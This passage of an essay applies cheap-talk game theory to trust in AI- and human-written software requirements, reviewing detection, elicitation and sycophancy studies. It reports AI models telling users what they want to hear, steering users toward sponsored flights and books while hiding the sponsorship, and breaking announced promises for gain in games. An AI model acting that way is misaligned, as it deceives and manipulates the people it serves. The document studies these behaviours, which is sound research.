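The owner could use software to judge instead, but early detectors were poor at this. Bencheikh and Höglund (2023), in *Exploring the Efficacy of ChatGPT in Generating Requirements*, tested one called Content at Scale, which flagged 8 of 60 ChatGPT requirements and 1 of 60 human-written ones. A flag was fairly strong evidence of AI authorship, since the detector flagged AI text eight times as often as human text, though that ratio rests on a single false alarm. The detector missed so many of the ChatGPT requirements that the absence of a flag was almost no evidence of human authorship.

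AI detectors wrongly flag some human authors more often than others. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Of these essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Hymel and Johnson hired freelancers worldwide and required only conversational English, so an early detector might have wrongly flagged the work of many of them. Schnell also notes that a score such as "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the text, the probability that the author used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that looks machine-made.

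General-purpose models have since become very good at this task. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them a single document and a simple prompt, with no tools or examples. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. On a much larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. This matched the performance of Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector whose maker employs one of the study's authors.

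The table below uses these rates to show how much each reader's verdict should change an owner's estimate of who wrote the text, if the owner starts out thinking a human and an AI equally likely.

| Reader and text | Said "AI" of AI text | Said "AI" of human text | Chance of AI after "AI" | Chance of AI after any other verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, requirements documents (Hymel and Johnson) | 60.5% | 58.1% | 51% | 49% |
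| Four evaluators, single requirements (Habib and colleagues) | 53.7% | 52.2% | 51% | 49% |
| Machine-learning readers, abstracts (Akpinar and colleagues) | 9.1% | 9.4% | 49% | 50% |
| Content at Scale, single requirements (Bencheikh and Höglund) | 13.3% | 1.7% | 89% | 47% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, mixed prose (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 3% |

The last row may be too favourable for the clinic's case. Carbon flagged 0.5% of a set of recent news articles that Pangram had classed as human. Some of these may really have been AI-written, but even if all were mistakes, an "AI" verdict would still put the owner's probability that AI wrote the document at about 99.5%. The kind of text is a bigger uncertainty, because Desai and colleagues used essays, news, fiction, peer reviews, academic writing and web text, but not requirements. Length shouldn't be a problem, since their documents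 averaged 751 words and GPT-4's in the 2025 comparison ran to very roughly 650. The templates might make detection harder, but a model that reads a whole document can still use the choice of features, their order and the reasons given for them. So it would be surprising if current models did as badly as Hymel and Johnson's participants, but this remains a guess until someone tests it.

Desai and colleagues also separate a text's prose from its ideas, by which they mean what the author decided to say. This distinction matters to the owner, who cares where the ideas came from when deciding what to build. An analyst might interview the receptionist, learn about the carers, and let a model write up the stories. Or a model might invent the video feature and an analyst put it into her own words.

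Fable 5.2 also recognised a person's ideas as human 99% of the time when a model had written them up or polished them. When people had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas, it traced the ideas to AI 98% of the time. Other strong models did worse on these stories. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 64% of them and Gemini 4 Argon on only 30%. So an owner who asks Argon might learn that a human wrote the sentences and wrongly conclude that a human also thought of the features.

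A detector can sometimes also identify which company's model wrote the text. For short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer 98% of the time. They did much worse with models from other developers, and mistook several of those models for Claude or GPT. Checking a thousand documents with GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate as Carbon, cost $27. Whether the owner knows who wrote her document may therefore depend mostly on whether she thinks to ask a model.

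### The belief that good work must be human

Hymel and Johnson's participants tended to attribute bad documents to AI. Among the documents that scored 3 or lower, they thought seven were written by AI and one by a human. The freelancers had probably written most of these low-scoring documents, because their scores varied far more than GPT-4's (a variance of 5.23 against 1.84).

The completeness ratings support the same conclusion. Participants were more likely to attribute a document to AI when they found it incomplete (75% for GPT-4's document and 67% for the freelancer's) than when they found it fully complete (57% and 56%). Probably few documents were rated incomplete, so the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support Hymel and Johnson's suggestion, based on the same ratings, that people associate complete documents with AI.

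Some of the reasons Akpinar and colleagues collected from their readers show the same belief. One reader attributed a Llama abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Another thought a human-written abstract was "not good academic writing perhaps written by an LLM". A similar belief may partly explain a result in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), where participants identified AI-written text as AI 58.6% of the time when its content was fake but only 44.6% of the time when it was legitimate. Fake stories may also contain oddities that reveal that a model wrote them.

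The correlation in the 2025 study might have arisen because participants decided that a human had written the documents they liked, or because they liked documents more when they thought a human had written them. Participants gave their scores before they were asked about authorship, which favours the first explanation. But experiments that control the label show that the second effect exists too. Akpinar and colleagues cite work in which people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI", and other work in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned the source.

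Labels don't always matter this much. When Akpinar and colleagues told readers how much a model had contributed to each abstract, average trust in the human-written and AI-edited abstracts rose substantially, while trust in the fully generated ones barely changed. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compares answers from therapists and language models. Participants identified both authors correctly for 45–60% of questions. Someone who assumed that there was one of each and guessed would be right half the time, though the paper uses a baseline of 16% for random answers. Participants who could tell the authors apart did not rate the answers significantly differently from those who couldn't.

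If the owner infers authorship from quality, she risks counting one impression twice. Suppose she finds the clinic's document clear and thorough, decides for that reason that an analyst wrote it, and then trusts the carer story more because analysts talk to receptionists. She now believes somebody made enquiries at her clinic because the document is polished, although a model can produce the same polish from her two-line brief. She may also take a clumsy document for a model's work and dismiss the carer story, when in fact a careful analyst who writes badly had made enquiries at the clinic.

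## What the author knows, and honest error

Real authors start out knowing much less than the perfectly informed firm in Crawford and Sobel's model. A firm that has read only a two-line brief doesn't know that carers phone on behalf of their relatives, so it can't report this, however honest it is.

### What each side knows

Each side has some of the information the document needs. The owner knows why she wants the app, what she can spend and which patients miss appointments. Her receptionist knows about the carers. The firm knows what text messages cost, how to stop two patients from booking the same slot, and what clients usually forget to ask for, such as a way to cancel. In the model, information flows only from author to reader, but in elicitation the reader has to inform the author first.

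In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues (2025) gave three models the slides and meeting minutes that analysts at Fincons, an IT consultancy, had used to specify part of a system for managing media rights. At least three of the analysts' user stories had no counterpart in any model's output, because the files contained too little about them. The analysts knew the missing details but had never written them down. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, run in mid-2024) are old, but a newer one given the same files could have filled the gaps only by guessing or asking questions.

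Who knows what also determines which mistakes the owner can catch. Economists sort a product's qualities by when the buyer can judge them: search qualities before buying, experience qualities through use, and credence qualities perhaps never. The clinic's requirements include all three:

- The owner can check at once that patients can book online and that the app shows the right opening hours.
- Only use will reveal whether a text the day before reduces missed appointments, or whether patients want video calls.
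- She may never be able to judge whether the app keeps an adequate record of who opened which patient's file. If nobody ever misuses her data, she can't tell good protection from luck.

In the carer story, this depends on whom the owner asks. She can't judge it from her desk, but her receptionist could confirm it in a minute.

Clients who rate documents blind mostly rate what they can check immediately. Credence qualities are the hardest case because the gap between what the firm knows and what the owner knows is widest there. A firm that specifies too much security out of caution may write the same user story as one that does it for the money, and the owner may never find out which kind of firm she hired.

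### Vagueness and error

In a partition equilibrium, the document is vague but true. An author that lacks knowledge can go wrong in ways the model leaves out. It can omit a need, such as the carers' accounts, or invent one by assuming that every clinic wants video. It can also fill pages with generic content that fits any booking app and contains nothing specific to the owner's.

The remedies also differ. Paying the firm a flat fee weakens its motive to be vague but doesn't teach it about carers. The firm's staff would learn about carers by spending an afternoon at the reception desk, but that wouldn't change the firm's interests.

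The reader's loss can measure the cost of error as well as the cost of bias. Suppose the firm has no bias, but with probability ε it misreads the clinic completely and reports a random scope between 0 and 1. Neither side can tell when this has happened. An owner who receives a report m knows that it is right with probability 1 − ε, and that otherwise her best guess is 0.5. She therefore approves (1 − ε)m + ε/2, which pulls every report slightly towards the middle. The variance of what she approves is (1 − ε)²/12, while the variance of the proper scope is 1/12. The difference is her loss:

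loss = (1 − (1 − ε)²)/12.

At ε = 0.1 the loss is 0.0158, more than the 0.0132 she loses to a firm that has a bias of 0.04 and always knows the truth. Her caution barely helps, since she would lose ε/6, or 0.0167, if she believed every report. As a rule of thumb, a modest error rate hurts her about as much as a bias half its size. An error rate of 8% is about as bad as a bias of 0.04, and 24% is about as bad as 0.12.

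She would lose about half as much if the firm knew when it was guessing and said so. She would then approve 0.5 in those cases and exactly the right scope in all the others, and her loss would be ε/12, or 0.0083. An unbiased firm has no reason to hide its ignorance, so she could believe the admission. A document that marks the carer story as an assumption is therefore more useful to her than the same document without the mark, provided the author can tell its assumptions from what the client told it. Sivakumar and colleagues' system gives some help with this by linking each requirement, stated or inferred, to passages in the interview transcript.

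Bias and error can also occur together. Suppose the firm has a bias of 0.04 and misreads one clinic in ten without knowing which. If it allows for its mistakes, its best estimates of the scope run only from 0.05 to 0.95. The bias is larger relative to this shorter scale, so at most three intervals are possible instead of four. The owner's loss is 0.0276, nearly the sum of the loss from bias alone and the loss from error alone.

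### When noise can help

A different kind of error can make advice more informative. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) studied a model in which the sender knows the state, but the receiver has a fixed probability of seeing a random message instead of the one sent and can't tell the difference. They found that, for almost every level of bias in the uniform-quadratic case, a small enough amount of this noise can make both sides better off.

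They trace the idea to the economist Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. In the clinic's version, the firm could have a bias of 0.3, which is too large for any communication in the original model. It can send the owner a recommendation for a larger app by post, or send nothing. If the post were reliable, silence would mean that the clinic needed very little, and the owner would approve a very small app. Firms just below any dividing line between sending and silence would then send the recommendation anyway, and the line would move down until every firm sent one.

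Now suppose the post loses about 13% of letters. Silence might mean a lost recommendation, so the owner approves 0.30 when she hears nothing and 0.57 when a letter arrives. A firm that sees a proper scope below 0.13 prefers 0.30 to 0.57, so it stays silent. The owner's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0700, and the firm gains as much as she does. For a bias like this one, any amount of noise is better than none. This is consistent with the abstract of the working-paper version, Board, Blume and Kawamura (2007), *Noisy Talk*.

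Noise reduces the loss substantially only when the bias b is close to 1/4 or above it. With the right amount of noise, these equilibria do as well as any impartial go-between could. In the uniform-quadratic case, the loss is then b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.0128 for a bias of 0.04 and 0.0352 for a bias of 0.12. Both figures are almost the same as without noise.

The conditions are also hard to meet with requirements documents. The author must know the truth and be unable to resend the message, and the reader must be unable to check whether it arrived intact. This might happen if the owner read only an AI summary that sometimes dropped a recommendation at random. If she can open the original or phone the firm, the noise and its benefit disappear. An invented requirement doesn't count as this kind of noise, because the author itself is mistaken. In the example with both bias and error, a higher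 error rate always leaves the owner worse off.

Conversation may be a more practical way to get a similar benefit. Blume and colleagues describe Krishna and Morgan's result that a meeting before the final message can leave both sides better off, even though only the sender knows anything about the state. A meeting at the clinic would have a further advantage, because the owner and her receptionist also know something about the state.

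### What experts make of the documents

Several studies have had experts grade AI-written requirements, mostly on how well the stories are written. In Pasquale and colleagues' study, two of the researchers scored each story on whether it describes a specific feature, gives a clear reason, states a problem rather than a solution, avoids ambiguity and avoids contradicting itself. They found at least one unacceptable fault in 16% of the analysts' stories, 20% of GPT-4o's, 23% of GPT-3.5's and 29% of Llama's. These percentages come from 13 to 20 stories per author, so each had only three or four faulty stories, too few to show who wrote better.

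They also interviewed the analyst who had written the original documents. She found the models' stories coherent but short on concrete functionality, and thought drafting with a model might save 10–15% of her time. The researchers acknowledge that she may have been biased because she was comparing the models' work with her own.

Quattrocchi and colleagues applied the same five criteria to 13,958 stories for the summer camp system, written by ten models from 2023 and 2024. An unacceptable fault appeared in 17% of the stories by Claude 3 Opus, 33% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63% of those by GPT-4, compared with 15% of those by students. Three of the researchers labelled only 153 stories by hand. Claude 3 Opus, the model that agreed with them most closely, then graded the full set, including its own stories.

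GPT-4 probably did poorly because its stories often left out the reason for the feature. It averaged 1.54 out of 3 on clarity of reasons, while the students averaged 2.68, and the grading guide gives the lowest mark to any story without a reason. A better prompt might have fixed much of this. More importantly for the owner, none of the five criteria measures whether the client needs the feature. The clinic's video story would probably pass because it has a specific feature and a clear reason.

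A second measure in the same study is closer to what she wants to know. Quattrocchi and colleagues took 53 reference stories from domain experts and counted how many had a close match among each author's stories. Claude 3 Opus matched 96% of them, GPT-4 75% and the students 53%. Under a stricter definition of a match, the figures were 85%, 43% and 15%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the models learned more from their interviews, because the interviews weren't the same. The models questioned another model that had all 53 stories in its prompt and could easily have passed on their wording, while the students had two 15-minute conversations with a person. Matches also depended on similarity between texts, which would reward an author for repeating the customer's phrases. The percentages seem to pool thirty runs of each model, and the work of thirty students, so a single document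 would probably cover less.

In a classroom experiment, experts also gave higher scores to work done with a newer model. Garcia, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model as a Support Tool for User Story Creation*, asked 28 undergraduates to write user stories and use cases for two invented products, using ChatGPT-4o for only one of them. Two professors of software engineering gave the work done with the model an average of 8.8 out of 10, and the work done without it 7.0. Students took an average of 6 minutes with the model and 12 without it.

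The gap in scores is larger than in Hymel and Johnson's comparison, but it isn't much better evidence that the requirements were right. The professors gave 0, 5 or 10 according to how fully a student had completed the task, so a complete but generic document could still score 10. They agreed with each other only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.295, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students worked from written scenarios, so they had no client whose hidden needs they could miss. Garcia and colleagues also report that the stories written with the model were more generic and resembled one another, and ten students mentioned generic answers as a drawback.

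*Context-aware LLMs for healthcare requirements engineering* compared requirements written by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, all current around the end of 2025, with those of human experts and found a poor match. The researchers varied the background material (none, the project proposal or research literature) and the role the model played (none, a paediatrician or a geneticist). They ran each combination of model, material and role 50 times, for 1,350 outputs. The background material reduced the number of requirements without bringing them closer to the experts', and the roles made little difference.

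A poor match doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since they may have listed real needs that the experts left out. But their outputs were very consistent from run to run, so asking the same model again may not catch its mistakes. If the owner asks the same model for a second document and finds the video story in both, she may have learned only that the model makes the same assumption every time.

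### How much AI interviewers find out

A model can ask the client instead of guessing, and benchmarks from 2026 measure how well models do this. In Jin and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V3.2 did best, uncovering 32% of a simulated client's hidden needs. GPT-5.2 uncovered 13% and Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered 8%. Claude stopped after about six of the 20 turns allowed, but GPT-5.2 used nearly all of them, so its low score wasn't due to a lack of time.

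These low scores partly reflect how the researchers set the models up. *From Chat to Interview* reports that GPT-5.1 also uncovered 13% in the same test, but reached 52% when its prompt described common interviewing mistakes. It reached 69% with a checklist of website topics and rules for choosing the next topic. Its score on visual style rose from under 1% to 55%, so the model could evidently ask about colours and layout but rarely did without the checklist.

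The checklist had an advantage because the researchers built it from other specifications in the same collection as the test cases. It would probably lead a model to ask the clinic's owner about search filters and page layout, but perhaps not about who phones on behalf of whom.

The simulated client also differs from a real one. Jin and colleagues replayed 33 real interviews and found that their client usually revealed requirements at the same points as the real people had. But they instructed it never to volunteer anything, while a receptionist might mention carers without being asked. The simulated client also has every hidden need written down for it to reveal, whereas even a good question may not bring out a real client's tacit knowledge.

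Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested newer models on 341 games, small apps and websites. Each model started with a request of about 13 tokens (word fragments), interviewed a simulated client for up to 20 rounds, and then wrote a requirements document. The reference documents listed an average of 193 detailed requirements each. Another model gave the new document 1 point for each requirement it covered, 0 for each it omitted and −1 for each it contradicted, and the score is the average of these points.

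The three types of simulated client were based on records of real developers working with coding agents. One answers precisely, one stays vague and one changes her mind.

| Model and release | Questions that uncovered something | Score, precise client | Score, vague client | Score, changeable client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, July 2026 | 20% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 28% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
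| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 27% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 27% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | 32% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Every model did worse with a vague client, so the quality of the document depended on the reader as well as the author. The average score rose from 0.21 when the models wrote straight from the request to 0.49 when they could ask questions first. Interviews also led to better software. The small apps GPT-5.6-Sol built scored 0.45 when it worked from the bare request, 0.54 when it worked from a document it had written without asking anything, and 0.94 when it worked from one it had written after an interview.

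GPT-5.6-Sol asked the least productive questions but wrote the best documents. It also scored highest when it couldn't ask anything, so some of its lead comes from good guessing. The test may make guessing easier than in practice. A language model reconstructed the reference documents from existing benchmarks, two researchers checked them, and GPT-5.6-Sol played the client. Needs that a language model is likely to come up with are probably overrepresented, and the needs of a clinic with unusual habits would be harder to guess.

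The scores give a rough idea of how much a good AI author still gets wrong. With the precise client, GPT-5.6-Sol's 0.84 means that it omitted or contradicted between 8% and 16% of the requirements, depending on the mix of omissions and contradictions. With the vague client, the range is 16% to 32%. These percentages aren't values of ε, since missing one detail is a much smaller mistake than reporting a random scope. Still, they suggest that an owner who gives vague answers has at least as much reason to worry about what the author doesn't know as about a small bias. Newer models are already available and may do better.

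None of the three benchmark studies tested a human analyst on the same interviews, so they can't show whether a model is likely to omit more than a person. The owner would need to know that before treating authorship as evidence about the carer story.

The scoring is also one-sided because Chen, Zhong and colleagues average over the requirements in the reference document. Adding features that the client never wanted doesn't lower a model's score unless they contradict something she did want. An author could raise its score by listing everything a booking app might include, and the video story would not lower it.

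## What the author wants, and how language models act on it

An author that knows exactly what the clinic needs may still write a document that serves the author's interests better than the owner's. Crawford and Sobel's worked example represents this motive as one fixed, known number, b. Analysts' motives and language models' habits can rarely be described so simply.

### Why an analyst might overstate the job

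A firm that bills by the hour earns more from a larger app, so it has the upward bias of the standard model. Once the owner has agreed to pay a fixed price, the bias reverses, because every feature the firm leaves out saves it money. The model still works with a negative b, but reports of a large scope are then precise and reports of a small one are vague. The hope of follow-on work can bias the firm in either direction. It might pad the first version, or leave out cancellations so that the owner has to come back for a second contract.

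Hymel and Johnson's freelancers had neither motive. They earned a fee for an hour's writing, and nobody had hired them to build the product. Their b was probably close to zero, so the 2025 comparison shows little about analysts whose firms profit from the scope.

The bias caused by fear of blame depends on how unsure the analyst is. Suppose an omission would hurt him four times as much as a feature nobody uses. He should then list any feature with more than a 20% chance of being needed, while the owner would want it only above 50%. If he knew that no patient wanted video calls, he would have no reason to list them. So an afternoon at the reception desk would reduce his bias as well as his errors. The list also protects him whether or not the owner acts on it, because she can't say he forgot the video feature if she turned it down herself. The document's content therefore affects his payoff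 directly, so in that respect it isn't cheap talk.

### Training on approval

Training could give a language model a slant, even though it isn't paid by the hour. Developers first train a model to predict text, then tune it on example answers to instructions, and then usually adjust it towards answers that people prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this last stage makes the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, often favour well-written sycophantic answers.

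Their own results suggest that this explanation is at best incomplete. They tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image. After instruction tuning but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

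The effect of each stage depended on the kind of sycophancy. Tülu 3, one of the three models, sided with users' opinions 72% of the time before any tuning, 85% after instruction tuning and 92% after preference training. Over the same stages, its rate of giving up correct answers fell from 59% to 51% to 45%. Approval may also have influenced the models earlier than these tests can show, if the example answers came from people or models that were trying to please. Either way, a developer who changed only the preference stage would probably leave most of the sycophancy in place.

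Sycophancy also affects which arguments a user hears. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make choices in ten of thirty tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model in this group, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

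An author can easily be sycophantic in a requirements document. If the owner's brief mentions that she has always liked the idea of video calls, the author can write a confident user story for them, with a plausible reason. A developer who trained a model on scores like those in the 2025 comparison, where clients rated how well each document matched their initial idea, would directly reward this sycophancy.

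### A pull towards the reader's own view

An author that wishes to please the owner is biased towards the scope she says she has in mind, not always towards a larger app. Let v be that scope, ω the scope she needs, and s, between 0 and 1, the strength of the pull towards v. The author would like her to approve (1 − s)ω + sv, so its bias is s(v − ω). It wants too large an app if she has overestimated her needs and too small an app if she has underestimated them. Their interests coincide if her estimate is right.

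This breaks the assumption that the author always wants more than the reader. Partition equilibria still exist, but the rule for the lengths of neighbouring intervals becomes

ℓ′ = ℓ + 4s(v − t),

where t is the cut between them. Intervals now get longer on the way up to v and shorter beyond it. For v = 0.5 and s = 0.2, there is an equilibrium with cuts at 0.273 and 0.727, which leaves the owner with a loss of 0.0112. The document is vaguest when she is about right. It is more precise when she is far wrong, because an author that wants to please her has little reason to say so unless it is true. There is also an equilibrium with four intervals, but her loss there is 0.0122, so the most intervals no longer means the best outcome for her.

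Suppose the author asks for the scope it wants and the owner believes it. Two owners have clinics that need a scope of 0.6, but one has 0.3 in mind and the other 0.7. With s = 0.2, they approve 0.54 and 0.62. Both have moved closer to the truth, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.08. As long as s is below 1, an owner does better to believe such an author than to stick to her own view. Believing an author with a constant upward bias can leave an owner worse off, because one who was right to begin with ends up with an app that is too large.

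Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence of this kind. Participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the chatbot than without it. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push participants further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, choices converged less, as they would with a larger s, but still ended up no further apart than without a chatbot. Their explanation is that users expect the slant and, on average, allow for it. The example of the two owners shows that users could converge even if they believed everything the chatbot said, provided its advice contained enough truth.

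An author writing requirements can easily fail to meet that condition. If it has seen only the owner's brief, it knows v but not ω, so it can do little more than restate her view in better prose. She may then take the agreement as confirmation. In the experiment, participants became more confident that they had chosen well, and their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. An owner whose model only restates her idea could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

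She has one advantage over the reader in the standard model. She knows what she told the author, so she knows which way a sycophantic document is likely to lean. She could also keep her guesses out of the brief, which would leave the author less to agree with.

### Advice with a sponsor

The company that deploys a model can give it a different slant through standing instructions that users don't see. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) with a simulated flight-booking assistant. The instructions suggested but did not require that the assistant prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. The assistant had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

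Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The models rarely lied about the flights, but they often left out information. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. All these models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may behave differently.

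The slant may be easy to remove if the user knows to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduces four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in every model, except where the sponsored product was harmful. The clinic's owner could ask for a table of features with their costs and the evidence for each, though nobody has tested whether this works for requirements.

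People who don't ask seem easy to steer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly picked a fifth of an e-book catalogue to be "sponsored". They then had 2,012 frequent readers choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot powered by one of five models.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
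|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The effect of the labels is the hardest result to reconcile with Crawford and Sobel. A reader who knows the author's bias should discount what the author says, yet the warning and labels reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be partly because little was at stake. Participants kept their book instead of taking a dollar about equally often in every condition, so the persuasion may mostly have moved them between books they liked equally well. The video feature would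 cost the owner far more, so she might read more carefully. But Salvi and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that telling her about the firm's interest would be enough.

A software firm could add a similar line to the instructions of a model that writes requirements, for example telling it to favour modules the firm has already built. The document would then have the firm's bias even if the model had none of its own.

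### Whether a language model can have interests

One objection is that a language model doesn't want anything. It produces likely text, and it neither gains nor loses whether the owner approves the video feature or refuses it. On this view, the language model has no payoff for −(a − ω − b)² to describe, and Crawford and Sobel's model applies to the firm that uses the language model, not to the language model itself.

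The usual reply is that the payoff only has to describe how the author chooses its messages. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained simple programs to play the Crawford–Sobel game. Each program was a table of numbers that recorded how well each choice had done so far. After enough rounds, the programs behaved much as the theory predicts for senders and receivers with interests, though few people would say that such a table wants anything.

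This shows that training can make a program act as if it had interests, but not that the training of any particular language model has done so. An author has a slant if its documents differ from the truth in a consistent way. It is strategic if it changes its documents when readers change how they interpret them. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a slant but isn't strategic, so anyone who knows about the error can subtract it. The argument that full honesty unravels depends on the author being strategic, so that it exaggerates more once it expects the owner to discount what it writes.

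The evidence on sycophancy and sponsorship shows that language models' output is slanted. If Yang and colleagues are right that much sycophancy comes from the text models learn to imitate, it may be closer to a habit than an aim. A habit can still cost the owner money if she doesn't know about it, but she could learn to correct for it.

Some evidence suggests that models also act on payoffs described in a prompt. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games, including one where fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch too much. Each model read that it had publicly announced an action, then chose privately what to do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 73% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise without harming the group,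 and 38% of those to gain at the group's expense. Their written reasoning mostly showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise, which Shi and colleagues call "unreflective payoff optimization".

The setup made promises easy to break, because the prompts told the models to maximise their payout and the researchers, not the models, chose the announcements. Messages that models write themselves may influence them more. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models played repeated two-player games. When the players could exchange a non-binding sentence before each round, they switched actions between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages, and their average payoffs rose.

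A model has no fixed bias b that it carries into every task, as the objection says, but a prompt can supply a payoff, and models often act on it. How a model then uses information that only it has is a separate question, and the Crawford–Sobel game is a direct way to test it.

### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the firm's role. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state, the bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message to the receiver. They used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with the same 200 randomly drawn states each time. They first ran four models, as they had registered in advance, and then added four newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. In total they logged 39,569 calls.

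They used normalised mutual information to measure how much the messages revealed. It is 1 if the message identifies which of twenty equal slices of the scale the state lies in, and 0 if it reveals nothing. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with the average for the models. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in equilibrium | Information in models' messages |
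|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full honesty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at every bias above zero they revealed far more than the theory allows. They typically stated the true number plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they reported were within 0.002 of that sum. A model that saw 0.60 with a bias of 0.12 would tend to write 0.72, much as some of Cai and Wang's senders named the action they wanted. The results were almost the same whether the prompt was neutral, stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff.

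The models might have played this way because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To check, the researchers told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The reasoning models then often named one of its intervals correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84–99% of messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four other models almost never did. This finding is based on the text of the messages, so it isn't affected by the error the researchers found and corrected in their scoring method.

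A model could state a correct interval without working out the strategy, because the formula is standard and probably appears in its training data. It might only have put in the number it was given. The researchers therefore ran a control in which they asked for two more intervals than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of messages, which suggests that it had checked the number. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2% and usually gave a bare label such as "Interval 9". GPT-5.5 may have computed the intervals in the first test, or it may have produced intervals for whatever number it received.

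None of the models adopted the equilibrium without the hint, and doing so would not have helped them in this test. The "receiver" was a statistical procedure the researchers fitted to each model's messages afterwards. If a model always added 0.12 to the true state, the procedure subtracted 0.12 and recovered the true state, so the model's loss was b², or 0.0144. Reporting only the two equilibrium intervals would have raised that loss to 0.0352 + 0.0144 = 0.0496. Vagueness helps a sender only if a more precise message would lead the receiver to an action the sender likes even less, which never happened with this receiver. The hint therefore raised the models' losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

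The experiment doesn't show that the models told the truth because doing so gave them a higher payoff. The prompts didn't explain how the receiver would interpret the messages, and the models got no feedback. The experiment also doesn't show that the models would stay as open if vagueness gave them a higher payoff. A requirements document also differs from the game because no prompt states the proper scope to six decimal places. An author that must judge the scope itself might exaggerate in ways that are much harder to undo.

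### What exaggeration costs the reader

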